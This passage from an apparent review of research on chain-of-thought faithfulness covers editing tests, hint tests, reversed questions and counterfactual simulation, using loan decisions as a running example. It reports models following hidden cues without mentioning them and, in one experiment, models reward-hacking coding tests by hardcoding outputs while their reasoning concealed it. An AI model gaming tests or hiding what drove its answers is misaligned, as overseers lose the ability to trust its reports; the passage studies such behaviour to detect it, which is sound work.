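Lanham and colleagues compared the model's answers with full reasoning to its answers with none. The reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA but fewer than 10% on the science questions. This fits the necessity argument, since the model could already answer nearly all the science questions without reasoning. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly affected accuracy.

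Errors changed more answers than cuts did in every set. Some of that difference may be chance, because the model rewrote the rest of the reasoning after each error, and rewriting can change the answer even when there is no error.

In the paraphrasing test by Lanham and colleagues, a model reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model wrote the rest. A changed answer is a bad sign in this test because the original wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss, although the paraphrase may instead have altered the meaning. Accuracy was similar after paraphrasing, which is evidence against such hidden information.

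**Replacing the reasoning with filler.** A model could use the extra tokens for calculations that it doesn't write down. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots of various lengths, and accuracy didn't improve over no reasoning at all, so for this model the benefit came from the words and not from the extra tokens. This may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained to use filler solved problems that they had previously failed.

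The same replacement can test a single answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replace the whole chain of thought with a single ellipsis and count the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. They use only one because earlier work found it more reliable than repeated filler. But a changed answer only shows that the answer depended on something in the text. It would also change if the text gave only half of the model's reasons.

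All four edits can produce text that the model would never have written. Barez and colleagues warn that the answer may then change because the input is strange. Removal tests for SHAP have the same problem.

### Later editing tests

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks studied. The necessity argument would predict this if stronger models can do more without the text. The finding is also a reason not to apply the 2023 percentages to current systems.

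*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) applied a simple version of the cutting test to newer models, using 100 school mathematics problems. It compared each model's answer after reasoning with its answer when told to give only a number. The two answers differed on 54% of the problems for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini-3-flash.

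These figures are not very reliable. When Mehta sampled five chains of thought per problem instead of one, Claude's figure rose from 27% to 89%. He scored each chain separately, so sampling more should have left the average about the same. GPT-5.2 also got only 78% of these fairly easy problems right, which suggests that the software sometimes misread its answers or cut them off. Either fault would make the reasoning seem to matter more than it did.

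Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Reliance Hypothesis*. They tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Half the subjects, such as world religions, mainly require knowledge, and the rest, such as algebra, mainly require reasoning. They expected a model to depend more on its written reasoning when it can't recall the answer, and models know less in languages with little training text.

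To insert an error, they replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. Their main measure was the drop in the log-probability of the original answer,

$$\Delta\log p=\log p(A\mid P,C)-\log p(A\mid P,C')$$

where $C'$ is the edited reasoning. This registers a loss of confidence even if the model still gives the same answer. On the knowledge questions, the one-word error moved the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba.

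The models produced a valid response to only 35% of the questions in Yoruba, compared with 97% in English, so the two percentages describe different sets of questions. Resck and colleagues therefore also looked at questions that a model had answered validly in both languages. On knowledge questions, the error changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On reasoning questions, the counts were 73 and 40. The imbalance was much larger for knowledge questions, as their hypothesis predicts.

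In three of the four editing tests on knowledge questions, answers depended more on the written reasoning as the amount of training text fell. The fourth test, which cut the reasoning short, showed no clear trend. The paraphrasing test measured something different from Lanham and colleagues' version, because the new paraphrases altered the reasoning so much that they changed the answer twice as often as the one-word error did. Resck and colleagues treat these paraphrases as another way of corrupting the reasoning.

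"Reliance" is a more accurate word than "faithfulness" for what Resck and colleagues measure. A Yoruba speaker who asks one of these models for a decision can be more confident that the written reasons had an effect on it. The tests don't show whether those reasons were complete, and the decision itself may be worse because the models have less knowledge to draw on in Yoruba.

### Measuring what passes through the text

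Editing tests depend on someone choosing the edits. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, tried to avoid this by measuring how much of the answer-relevant information goes from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, and how much goes directly from the prompt. They require the reasoning to have three properties:

- It is *sufficient* if a reader who sees only the reasoning can predict the answer. The measure is the entropy $H_q(A\mid C)$, the uncertainty that remains for a separate reference model $q$. Lower is better.
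- It is *complete* if the prompt adds nothing further. The measure is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid C)\big)$, which compares the model's normal answer probabilities with those it gives when the software blocks its view of the prompt at the moment of answering. Lower is better.
- It is *necessary* if the answer would change without it. The measure is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A\mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A\mid P)\big)$, where the software blocks the view of the reasoning instead. Higher is better.

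$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The invented cases below apply the last two measures to a model that refuses a loan with 90% probability when it is given all the information.

| | Refusal, seeing only the reasoning | Refusal, seeing only the application | Completeness measure | Necessity measure |
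|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision depends on the text | 88% | 60% | 0.002 | 0.23 |
| The text plays no part | 50% | 90% | 0.37 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the "or" rule from the discussion of Shapley values, with the reasoning and the application in place of income and guarantor. Blocking either one alone doesn't change the decision, so the measures can't show which one the model used.

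Sufficiency is easy to satisfy, because reasoning that ends with "so the loan should be refused" lets any reader predict the answer, whether or not it was fixed before the model wrote the reasoning. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this, so they require all three properties.

They also use measures based on gradients. Let $g_t$ be the size of the effect that a tiny change in the model's representation of token $t$ has on the answer's loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds that answer. Adding up $g_t$ separately over the tokens of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer gives three sums, $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$. The gradient measure of necessity is the reasoning's share of the total:

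$$\frac{G_C}{G_P+G_C+G_A}$$

The prompt's share serves as a measure of how far the answer bypasses the reasoning.

Jia and colleagues tested the measures on science questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. According to a panel of four language models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen as more faithful. The divergence measure of necessity ranked the two models in the opposite order, possibly because the prompt still contains the hint after the software has blocked the reasoning. A model that wrote "the hint points to C" could then still answer C, and its reasoning would look unnecessary.

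This validation is weak because it compares only two models, and a worthless measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The gradient measures may also be sensitive to length, since a longer chain of thought has more tokens to add up, and they need white-box access. Jia and colleagues suggest that outsiders run the divergence measures on an open reference model. They concede that the necessity version then measures how the reference model uses the text, which may differ from how the original model used it.

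### Training a model to use its reasoning

Jia and colleagues then tried to make models depend more on their reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their most consistent method keeps the rewards the same but lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.

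In one experiment, models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs. They earned a reward if the program passed tests they could see, so they could cheat by writing a table of the correct output for each visible test. With every training method, the models eventually passed nearly all the visible tests, but the 4-billion-parameter model passed only about a third of the hidden ones.

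After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the cheating. It described a search for bugs, but the answer then contained the table. After the modified training, the model still cheated, but the table usually appeared in the reasoning too, so a reader could see the cheating. The gradient measures also improved, but this is less impressive because the training method works on closely related quantities.

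A third experiment suggests that the effect can carry over to inputs that were not in the model's training. A model trained on ordinary mathematics problems, with no hints, was later given wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a model with standard training did, but its reasoning continued to mention them, while the other model's reasoning mentioned them less and less as training went on.

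It is unclear how much this would help with loans. In the programming task, anyone who reads the final program can see the table, so the reasoning adds little. A more honest chain of thought would be most useful for a decision like "refuse", where a reader can't tell the causes from the output. Jia and colleagues haven't tested their method on decisions of this kind.

### Which steps matter

Even if the reasoning as a whole affects the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared the steps that look important with those that change the likely outcome. They had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems and split the reasoning into steps. At each step, they let the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of step $a$ after text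 $s$, which they call its advantage, is

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the probability of reaching that answer before the step and $Q(s,a)$ is the probability after it.

Two steps in one solution to a geometry problem look almost the same. The first mentions a possible error in the model's setup of the problem, and it had no effect on the probability. The second mentions the coordinates of point A as the possible location of the error, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

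Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be fairly sure that it moved the probability by more than ten percentage points. For the smallest model, with its longer reasoning mode switched off, only about 2% of steps were consequential. They then asked other language models, rather than people, to judge each step's importance from the text. They scored the resulting rankings by average precision, which is 1 if all the consequential steps come first. Even a perfect judge would score below 1, because 50 continuations give only an estimate of each step's effect. The best judge that hadn't been trained for the task scored a ninth of the realistic maximum on problems like those used to train the other judges, and a sixth of it on a different set.

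Judges that had trained on examples did better, but mainly when the original answer was wrong.

| | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Trained judges | 0.18 to 0.32 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Realistic maximum | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

Du and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be easier for judges partly because the model often invents the answer in its last line, so a judge can do well just by pointing to that line. People might do better than these judges, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

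The other 98% of steps may still affect the decision, because advantage measures only whether a step changed the *expected* outcome. If the model writes "the applicant missed a payment" every time it considers an application, the outcome is just as predictable before that sentence as after it, so the sentence has an advantage of zero even if the decision depends on it completely. Du and colleagues make the same point about logic problems, where a step can be necessary for the answer and still score zero because the model would always have produced it.

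The same caution applies to Du and colleagues' finding about longer reasoning. With that mode on, the share of responses in which the smallest model was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each of the 50 continuations included new reasoning, so the figure shows only that the reasoning reliably leads to the correct answer. Testing whether the model had already settled on an answer before writing would require probing its internal state.

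## Whether the reasoning names the factors that changed the decision

An investigator has to know that a factor, such as the applicant's postcode, changed the decision before they can catch a chain of thought that omits it. The simplest way to find out is to add the factor to the input and check whether the decision changes.

### The hint test

A hint test adds a cue to a question and, where the cue changes the answer, checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

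1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether the reasoning in the hinted run acknowledges the hint.

The mention rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions with and without a hint. It switches to the hinted option 40 times, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, so the rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint didn't change those answers.

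Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so some of the 40 answers might have changed without the hint. If 8 of them would have changed anyway, and none of those 8 mentions the hint, then the hint changed only 32 answers and the rate is 10 out of 32, or 31%. In general, with *n* switched answers, *m* mentions and *c* switches due to chance, the corrected rate is

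$$\frac{m}{n-c}$$

provided that no chance switch mentions the hint. An investigator can estimate *c* by asking the 100 questions again without a hint and counting how many answers move to the option that the hint would have named.

### What hint tests have found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they biased the prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority figure, and found that the models followed these cues without mentioning them.

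Reasoning models did better on a similar test two years later. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The same year, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint and got lower figures. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

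Young then ran much the same test on 12 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download), using 498 questions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as a strict judge, the rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied little with model size but a lot with the type of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Mention rate, strict judge |
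|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

Young suggests that models find it harder to admit deference to an expert or to their own earlier answers, and that safety training may have taught them to discuss rule-breaking openly. This is plausible, but chance could also explain some of the pattern. Young doesn't subtract the switches that would have happened without the hint, though his data allow a rough estimate of them. A sixth hint, which only reordered the options so that the wrong answer came first, led to 186 switches in 5,976 runs. If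 about 186 switches under every hint happened by chance and didn't mention the hint, excluding them raises the mention rate for the earlier-conversation hint from 35.5% to 50%, but raises the rate for the stolen answer key only from 79% to 84%. The reordering may have caused some switches itself, so 186 is probably too many. Still, chance lowers the mention rate more for weaker hints.

Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit (the one about the stolen key even included an instruction to use it), the two studies scored mentions differently, and the provider may have updated the model since the earlier test.

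### What counts as a mention

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 switched answers to see how much the choice of method affects the results. The first method searched the reasoning for phrases that pointed to the hint, such as a reference to the professor. The second ran the same search and passed the cases without a match to a panel of three language models. In the third, the Sonnet judge decided whether the hint served as a *reason* for the answer.

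| | Phrase search | Search, then panel | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hints | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Professor | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Earlier conversation | 67.9% | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Data tags | 59.8% | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, all hints | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |

The professor hint shows the problem best. In 883 cases the search and panel found an acknowledgement that the strict judge rejected, while the reverse happened only twice. A typical disputed case mentions the professor's view, then presents an independent analysis that reaches the same answer. The phrase search counts this as a mention, but the strict judge rejects it because the text gives the analysis, not the professor's view, as the reason for the answer.

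Both scores are defensible, but they measure different things. Each of these cases was sampled because the model changed its answer when the hint appeared. If the hint caused the change, "I also arrive at B" misreports how the model reached B, so the strict judge is right to reject it as an account of the decision. But a reader would still learn that the professor's opinion was in the prompt, and could ask to have the question run again without it. An auditor who only wants a warning can therefore use the looser score.

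The choice of method also affects which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the search and panel, with 98.9%, and seventh under the strict judge, with 68.3%. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, which isn't enough to choose between two models in the middle of the list, although *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two methods.

None of the three methods had human labels to check against. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* did compare its judge, a small open model, with labels by its authors, Zaman and Srivastava. The judge agreed with them 80% of the time, but they had labeled only 36% of the mentions it reported, and it found only 31% of the mentions they had labeled. When mentions are rare, a judge can agree with people most of the time by reporting none.

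### Thinking text and final answers

The rates so far are for the model's chain of thought, which users seldom see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related words separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer. Models had followed the hint in 10,506 cases.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
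| Neither | 11.8% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. The models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B used hint-related words in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers, while Qwen3.5-27B used them in the chain of thought but not in the answer in only 19.6% of cases.

In *Lie to Me*, Young calls this gap suppression, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer and, going by Young's description, didn't ask for reasons. A model that replies only "B" omits the hint along with everything else that might have influenced its answer. A fairer test of concealment would ask for the reasons and check whether they mention the hint.

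The word search is crude. Its lists include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could appear in reasoning about almost any question, and a long chain of thought has more chances to contain one of them than a short answer does. The 11.8% with no match anywhere could therefore underestimate the share of unacknowledged hints, although any paraphrased mentions that the search missed would inflate the figure.

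### Cues that arrive through tools

In these tests the hint is part of the user's message. A lending system that acts as an agent would probably get most of its facts by calling tools, for example to retrieve bank records or emails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models mention cues in tool results as readily as cues in the user's message, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. Their dataset, FACE-Eval, has 5,000 prompts with a cue and 100 without.

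In each prompt, the user asks for a view on an issue such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals which side the user prefers. The cue is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model has to infer the preference. The same text appears either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. The researchers wrote the tool call into the conversation beforehand, so the test doesn't cover a model's own choice of what to look up.

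They also set a stricter standard than mention. The reasoning has to state an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference, and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning states this intention, then the share of all answers that follow the preference without saying so is

$$U=F(1-V)$$

*U* is useful because *V* alone can be misleading. If a model follows 10% of preferences and mentions none of them, *V* is 0 and *U* is 10%. A model that follows 80% and mentions half of those has a much higher *V*, but its *U* is also higher, at 40%.

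All 15 open-weight models stated the intention less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. They also stated it less often for raw material than for a summary. *U* was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results in every model. A second judge from another developer gave higher values of *V* for every model but reproduced the main findings.

When eleven of the models were asked to identify the preference directly, each was right more than 80% of the time. Summaries also led to more open reasoning than raw material did among pairs of cues that the models rated about equally clear, so difficulty in reading the raw material doesn't fully explain the difference. Coincidence is harder to rule out, because a model that ignored the preference might still have taken the user's side, and it would have had no intention to state. To limit this, Gema and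 colleagues counted only scenarios where the same model took no firm position without a cue.

When models were told to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, the difference in *U* between tools and messages narrowed for seven models but widened for four. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, most of the narrowing was not an improvement, because it came from the models more often adopting preferences in the user's message without saying so. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning had small and inconsistent effects. More reasoning effort reduced *U* in both GPT-OSS models, but had no clear effect in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

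### Reversed questions

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from ordinary influences. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for omissions without planting hints. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" A model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself. If it does so consistently, something other than the facts about X and Y is probably affecting its answers.

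When researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned correctly about hemispheres and said no. When they reversed the question, it argued that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of one another, and said no again. Either argument could pass on its own, but the model answered "no" 198 times out of 200 to the original question and 126 times out of 200 to the reversed one.

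The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions on subjects such as geography and film release dates, with ten responses to each question. To count as unfaithful, a pair had to meet three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least five points across all questions of that type.
- The question it did worse on had a correct answer that went against this leaning.

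| | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure is two pairs out of 4,834. These percentages are shares of all pairs, while those from hint tests are shares of changed answers, so the two can't be compared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can therefore have the best result here and still omit three-quarters of the hints that changed its answers in Chen and colleagues' test. All of these models are now old, and the reasoning models' low rates suggest that newer systems seldom fail the pair test. More thinking doesn't always help, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse when allowed up to 64,000 tokens, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer where it had declined to give one under a lower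 limit.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in word order might instead lead a model to recall different facts, which then determine its answer. In that case, the written reasoning would describe the decision faithfully even though its facts were wrong. But the models often kept their facts for one version of a question and altered them for the other, in the direction that supported the preferred answer. The researchers also found signs of this preference inside the model before the reasoning began. Random variation accounts for some of the flagged pairs. When the eight models with the lowest rates answered each question many more times, on average only 76% of their flagged pairs still met the conditions.

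A lender could run the same test by asking the system which of two applicants is the safer borrower, then asking again with their order swapped. If the system usually picks whichever applicant is listed first, the order is affecting its decisions, and its written reasons probably won't mention that.

### Changing the facts of a case

For most decisions, the important question is whether the reasoning names the facts that mattered. An investigator can change one fact in an application, measure how much the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that fact. Atanasova and colleagues did this in 2023 by inserting words into a text and, when the prediction changed, checking whether the explanation reflected the inserted words.

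*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel et al., 2024) argues that counting only flipped predictions wastes information. An edit that raises the probability of refusal from 49% to 51% changes the decision, while a much larger shift from 51% to 95% does not. The paper's measure therefore uses the whole shift in the model's probabilities and checks whether explanations are more likely to mention edits that cause larger shifts. An explanation that lists every fact in the file omits nothing, but it gets no credit under this measure because its mentions don't vary with the size of the effects.

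*Walk the Talk?* (2025) takes a similar approach to broader concepts, such as an applicant's gender. It compares each concept's causal effect on the answer with how often the model's explanations cite that concept as an influence. Explanations are faithful to the extent that the two match. The invented figures below illustrate this for a loan.

| Factor changed | Shift in the probability of refusal | Explanations that cite it |
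|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 40 points | 90% |
| Postcode | 30 points | 0% |
| Income | 15 points | 80% |
| Purpose of the loan | 2 points | 60% |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.04, so the explanations are useless as a guide to which factors changed the decision. Without the postcode row, the correlation is 0.93, so an investigator who didn't think to change the postcode would have concluded that the explanations were excellent.

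Several recent studies vary the factors most important to anti-discrimination law. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives language models identical résumés under different names, and reports that uncovering the biases took several kinds of question. Removing names doesn't solve the problem. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés and found that languages still revealed ethnicity and hobbies revealed gender. Résumés with markers of Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those with markers of Malay or Indian women. Asking the models for a rationale didn't reliably reduce the bias, and may have increased it in some models.

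Proxies like these make it hard to score whether an explanation mentions the factor that changed the decision. Suppose researchers change a candidate's hobby to one that reveals gender. The model then ranks the candidate lower, and its stated reason is that the hobby suggests a poor fit with the team. This explanation names the hobby but not the gender. Whether it passes depends on whether the investigator counts the hobby or the gender as the factor.

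*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searches directly for influences that models leave out of their reasoning in hiring, university admissions and lending decisions. For the lending task, a language model acts as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications. A factor counts as an unverbalized bias if it has a statistically significant effect on the decisions and the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. In the hiring task, some significant effects of gender and race don't count, because the models did mention gender or race in their reasoning. Such a mention isn't necessarily an admission, since a model can write that gender should play no part in a decision that depends on gender.

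The significance test, known as McNemar's test, looks only at pairs of applications where one version succeeds and the other fails. If *b* applications fail only in the female version and *c* fail only in the male version, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

With 60 and 30 such failures, the test statistic equals 10. A value at least this large would occur by chance about 0.16% of the time if sex made no difference, which is strong evidence in a single planned test. But a search that tries 100 factors needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. The study uses the usual Bonferroni correction, which lowers a 5% threshold to 0.05%. Because 0.16% is above that threshold, the search would not report the 30 extra refusals. Finding no effect of sex in a broad search is therefore weaker evidence that sex made no difference than finding none in a test designed for sex alone.

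### What an unnamed factor proves

Zaman and Srivastava think researchers have concluded too much from omissions. A written explanation has to compress what happens in a very large network, so it will leave things out, and they see many of the apparent failures as incomplete rather than false. Completeness is one of the four conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful chain of thought, so the disagreement is partly about the word "faithful", but Zaman and Srivastava also support their view with two experiments.

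In the first, they generated 128 responses per question and calculated the chance of finding at least one that mentions the hint among *k* responses that followed it. If *n* responses followed the hint and *c* of those mention it, this chance is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For a hint attributed to a professor, the chance rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. It hardly rose in these small models when the hint was in data tags or in black squares marking the suggested option. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the professor's influence was often present but that the model only sometimes reported it.

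The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because a refused applicant gets only one explanation. A model that mentions the hint 13% of the time would have a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a steady rise with *k*, the number of attempts, indicates incomplete reporting rather than occasional luck, but the chance of at least one success rises with more attempts in either case.

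The second experiment is more persuasive. It separates the influence that a hint has through the reasoning from the influence it has directly. Let $P$ and $C$ be the original prompt and its reasoning, $P_h$ and $C_h$ the hinted versions, and $A_h$ the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect}=p(A_h\mid P_h,C)-p(A_h\mid P,C)$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=p(A_h\mid P,C_h)-p(A_h\mid P,C)$$

averaged over questions. In an invented loan case, the probability of refusal is 30% when the application has no postcode. Adding the postcode but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 35%, a direct effect of 5 points. Leaving the postcode out but substituting the reasoning that the model wrote when it saw the postcode raises it to 65%, an indirect effect of 35 points. The new reasoning might dwell on the applicant's "unstable finances" and never mention the postcode, yet most of the postcode's influence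 passes through it.

For the professor hint, all three small models showed a clear indirect effect on all three sets of questions, even though the judge had found no mention of the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in data tags, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. In one larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning worked against the data tags. The poor judge weakens these results because it may have missed mentions of the hint in some of the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava report reaching the same conclusions when they repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained no hint words, but that check didn't cover this experiment.

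Given their result, a failed hint test doesn't prove that the model made up its reasoning after the decision, because reasoning that omits the hint may still have helped to produce the decision. The omission also doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

But the refused applicant is hardly better off. In the loan case, "unstable finances" did lead to the refusal, but the applicant still has no way of learning that the postcode led to "unstable finances". If the law forbids using the postcode, the text has left out the fact an investigator most needs. Whatever happened inside the model, the investigator can show that the postcode changed the decision and the text left it out by comparing paired applications and searching the text, as long as they allow for chance and report how they scored the mentions.

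A high mention rate for one factor may not hold for another. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 98.1% of the stolen answer keys that changed its answers, but this is weak evidence about whether it would acknowledge an applicant's race. Another model Young tested, Qwen3.5-27B, acknowledged the grader's expected answer 96.4% of the time but the professor's opinion only 24.2% of the time, by the strict judge's count.

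## Whether an explanation predicts decisions on altered cases

A hint test covers only the factor the investigator planted. An investigator can also test an explanation by using it to predict other decisions. Suppose a lender's system writes "refused because income is below 30,000". This implies the same applicant would get the loan with an income of 35,000. If the system still refuses at 35,000, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

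Researchers call this test counterfactual simulation. An observer reads the application, the decision and the explanation, then predicts the system's decisions on altered copies of the application. Many altered cases are easy to guess, so these predictions need to be compared with predictions made without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the observer predict first without the explanation and then with it. The observer sees the original answer both times, so knowing that answer can't account for any improvement.

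Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure the improvement as a share of the room that was left for it:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the observer's accuracy rises from 70% to 85%, the gain is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5, so the explanation has halved the observer's error rate. A negative gain means the explanation misled the observer.

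The observer can be a person or another language model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, which was only fairly well. The choice of observer affects the score, because an expert may predict well without the explanation and so gain little from it, while a weak observer may benefit from any competent discussion of the case.

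### Choosing the altered cases

An explanation can pass this test even if it omits a factor that the altered cases never vary. Suppose the lender actually requires an income of 30,000 in certain postcodes and 20,000 everywhere else. An applicant who lives in one of those postcodes and earns 28,000 gets the explanation above.

| Altered case | Prediction from the explanation | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|
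| Income 35,000, same postcode | Approve | Approve |
| Income 29,000, same postcode | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income 28,000, postcode elsewhere | Refuse | Approve |

The explanation looks perfect without the last row. Even if one altered case in 20 moves the applicant elsewhere, the observer can still be right 95% of the time.

Chen and colleagues' procedure would probably miss a factor that the explanation omits. They had language models read each explanation and write related questions, then dropped the questions for which the explanation implied no answer, so the remaining questions mostly varied what the explanation already mentioned. Mayne and colleagues instead used existing datasets, pairing cases that differed in at most two factors. This lets any recorded factor vary, whether or not the explanation mentions it, and keeps the combinations realistic. It still can't vary factors missing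 from the records.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for the relevant factors case by case. Their software finds surprising behaviour, mostly in real conversations, and an AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B claimed in 26 of 30 responses that a line of code, randomNum(10, 2), returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. Few investigators would have thought to vary the parameter names. The agent can still miss causes, since it only tests its own guesses.

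Each case also needs repeated runs because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, both the answers and the explanations can vary. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective only if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is at most 15 points.

### Do explanations help observers?

Early results were discouraging. In a study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, with the explanation that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer for pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it would not be hard to find. On yes-or-no questions, people who used explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict the models' answers to related questions were right about 80% of the time. Their accuracy had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with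 how plausible people found the explanations.

The 80% is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have predicted without the explanations. But when they made the models justify the answer the models had not chosen, accuracy fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can at least detect very bad explanations.

Mayne and colleagues included the missing comparison and got a more positive result. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models, mostly smaller, acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers predict its decisions, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. The average gain was only 6% on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

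Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models were using information about themselves by replacing each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
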